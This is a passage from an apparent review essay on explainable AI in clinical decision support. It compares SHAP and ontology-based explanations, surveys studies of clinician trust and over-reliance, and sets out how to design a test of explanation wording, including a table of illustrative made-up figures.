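| Trust (out of 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP raised every score, and the clinical explanation raised them further. Despite the extra text, agreement that the system was "unnecessarily complex" stayed at about 2 out of 5 in all three formats.

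The effect varied between groups. Among emergency staff, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the clinical explanation. Among surgical staff, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is the most direct evidence that experts respond better to an attribution when it comes with an explanation in their own terms. It is not evidence for ontologies in particular, because the third format had more information and more text than the second, as well as clinical language. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) suggests that the text alone could matter a great deal. In its experiments, medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted another attribution method more than SHAP. Once the researchers controlled for format, the only clear advantage was for the other method's text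 over SHAP's chart.

To find out what an ontology adds, a study would need a version of the explanation that states the SHAP values in plain sentences with the original feature names. If clinicians did as well with "code group 98 added 9 points" as with "repeated diagnoses of hypertension added 9 points", the benefit would come from using sentences. Equal performance seems unlikely for codes, but quite possible for features that already have clear names.

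The experiment also does not show whether the clinicians made better decisions, because a higher weight of advice is an improvement only if the advice is right.

### What 31 clinical studies measured

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in systems that support clinical decisions. Clinicians' attitudes were mostly positive in 20 studies and neutral in the other 11.

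That result is less impressive than it sounds. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more. Surveys were the main method in 16 studies, so much of the evidence is what clinicians said about the explanations. The review also included only papers from leading journals and conferences, which may be less likely to publish small studies that found no benefit.

Still, few clinical studies involve people at all. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites a paper titled "Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans".

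The neutral results are useful for designing explanations. In a study of diabetes, doctors found reasoning from existing clinical guidelines easier to understand than a model's prediction with SHAP values. In a study of dangerous heart rhythms, clinicians said that seeing the main features could increase their confidence, but many did not change their decisions. Gambetti and colleagues group the kidney-disease dashboard with studies whose explanations clinicians could not always act on. Only 12 of the 31 teams consulted clinicians before building their systems.

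Experience also affected how clinicians responded, but not always in the same way. Less experienced clinicians in one study found the explanations mentally demanding, while senior clinicians in another had more trouble fitting the system into their work. A test with medical students may therefore be a poor guide to how consultants will respond.

### How a plausible explanation supports a wrong prediction

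Doctors often judge an explanation by whether it makes medical sense. One clinician interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* approved of a SHAP chart because the top feature was what they "would have guessed at first glance". This is a reasonable way to check a model, but it is weak evidence that any single prediction is correct.

Suppose the patient in the hospital example never had pneumonia. A doctor suspected it and ordered a scan, and someone entered the code for pneumonia before the scan came back clear. The model predicts 142 hours, but it would have predicted 120 from a correct record. The explanation that pneumonia accounts for 14 hours describes the model accurately, and pneumonia does keep people in hospital longer. A doctor who checks only whether the reason is plausible will accept the prediction.

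An ontology can make this mistake harder or easier to notice. If the display replaces "pneumonia" with "lung disease", and the patient also has mild asthma, the doctor may see nothing odd. If the concept links back to the code, its date and the scan report, the doctor can find the mistake in seconds. The clinician who asked how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease was able to ask because the dashboard named the fracture. A broader label such as "injury" might not have prompted the question.

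Studies with clinicians suggest that explanations often raise confidence more than they improve judgement. Gambetti and colleagues describe an evaluation in which 116 clinicians used heatmaps to diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer. The heatmaps did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy, but they clearly increased confidence and trust. In a study of sleep recordings, explanations were good at convincing technicians that a prediction was right but did not help them recognise ambiguous predictions.

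In a thesis on a system that recommends hospital or home care for COVID-19 patients, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the system's suggestions 86% of the time, although only 50% of them were correct. Even if every suggestion they rejected was wrong, they followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong suggestions, or 72%. This suggests over-reliance, but it does not show that the explanations caused it, because the clinicians might have followed suggestions without explanations just as often. The sample was probably also small, since *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a published study from the same project, had ten participants.

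Explanations can also help people resist errors. Gambetti and colleagues report an experiment in which radiologists worked with either a good or a poor AI system, with or without explanations. Those who used the poor system learned false things from it, but fewer when they could see heatmaps of what had influenced it. This is probably because a radiologist can compare a heatmap with the scan and see that the system relied on the wrong area. In the hospital example, the link from "pneumonia" to the scan report would serve the same purpose.

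### Liking and reliance

Asking experts whether they trust a system is not a good way to find out whether they will follow it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors considered an AI system's suggestions for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 on average, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the suggestions.

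*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians trusted some versions of the AI system's advice less than the Centor score, a standard checklist for throat infections, but were more likely to agree with the AI. The healthcare providers who tested Doctor XAI also followed advice more when it was explained, without reporting more trust. In the experiment with 63 clinicians, however, those who reported more trust and satisfaction accepted more of the advice. Since trusting advice and following it don't always go together, a study has to measure both.

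Many studies still measure only whether experts approve of the explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model wrote from SHAP values for heartbeat recordings. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. A hospital would also need to know how many of them would notice that a diagnosis was wrong after reading a report explaining it.

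### Designing a sound test

The participants should be people who would use the model in their work, such as ward doctors for the hospital model. Each of them should see some predictions alone, some with an attribution that uses the original feature names, and some with the same attribution expressed in the ontology's concepts. All the explanations should be similar in length and format. Including a few explanations taken from a different patient's prediction also helps. If doctors find these just as convincing, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content.

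The cases must have known outcomes and include wrong predictions, which the Doctor XAI study left out. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 19 intensive-care physicians safe and unsafe AI recommendations and recorded where they looked. With written or simulated cases, researchers can include wrong predictions without endangering patients.

Part of the test should measure whether doctors understand the model. After reading the explanation, they could predict what the model would return for the same patient without pneumonia. Someone who answers 128 hours has misread the attribution, and the developer can change the wording. The correct answers must come from running the model, not from the explanation. Otherwise the test will mark people correct for believing a misleading summary, as the test for Trepan Reloaded could. *Do LLM Self-Explanations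 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this kind of test for language models. Its 28 volunteers were students, so its method is a useful example but its choice of participants is not.

Another part should measure reliance separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The made-up figures below are for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient will need a bed for more than five days, so a doctor who rejects the model's answer chooses the other one.

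| Explanation | Follows correct predictions | Follows wrong predictions | Right decisions if the model is 80% accurate | Right decisions if it is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 68% | 66% |
| Attribution | 80% | 40% | 76% | 72% |
| Attribution in domain concepts | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |

With a model that is right 80% of the time, the domain wording leads to the most correct decisions, and doctors would probably say they liked it best. But they follow nine out of ten wrong predictions. If the model's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because another hospital starts using it, the same wording leads to fewer correct decisions than no explanation. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy at the first hospital would recommend the most dangerous version. Doctors who followed the model every time would do even better there, with 80% of their decisions correct.

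Small studies cannot reliably measure how an explanation's wording affects whether doctors follow wrong predictions. If doctors follow 40% of wrong predictions with one wording and 60% with another, a study needs about 95 decisions on wrong predictions for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each doctor makes several of the decisions, because a trusting doctor will tend to follow all of them. With sixteen participants, the median in the survey, each would have to judge at least six wrong predictions per wording.

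Because experts' time is expensive, some researchers want to replace part of this work with AI. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) proposes using AI models as stand-ins for participants. In one task, the AI plays a participant who studies some examples with explanations and then predicts the outcome of a new case. This could be a cheap way to find confusing sentences before a study begins. However, the features in that task are called X1 to X5, so it cannot test whether familiar concepts help. To show whether doctors would catch the mistaken pneumonia code, the AI would also need a ward doctor's knowledge and would have to overlook the same things a busy doctor does.
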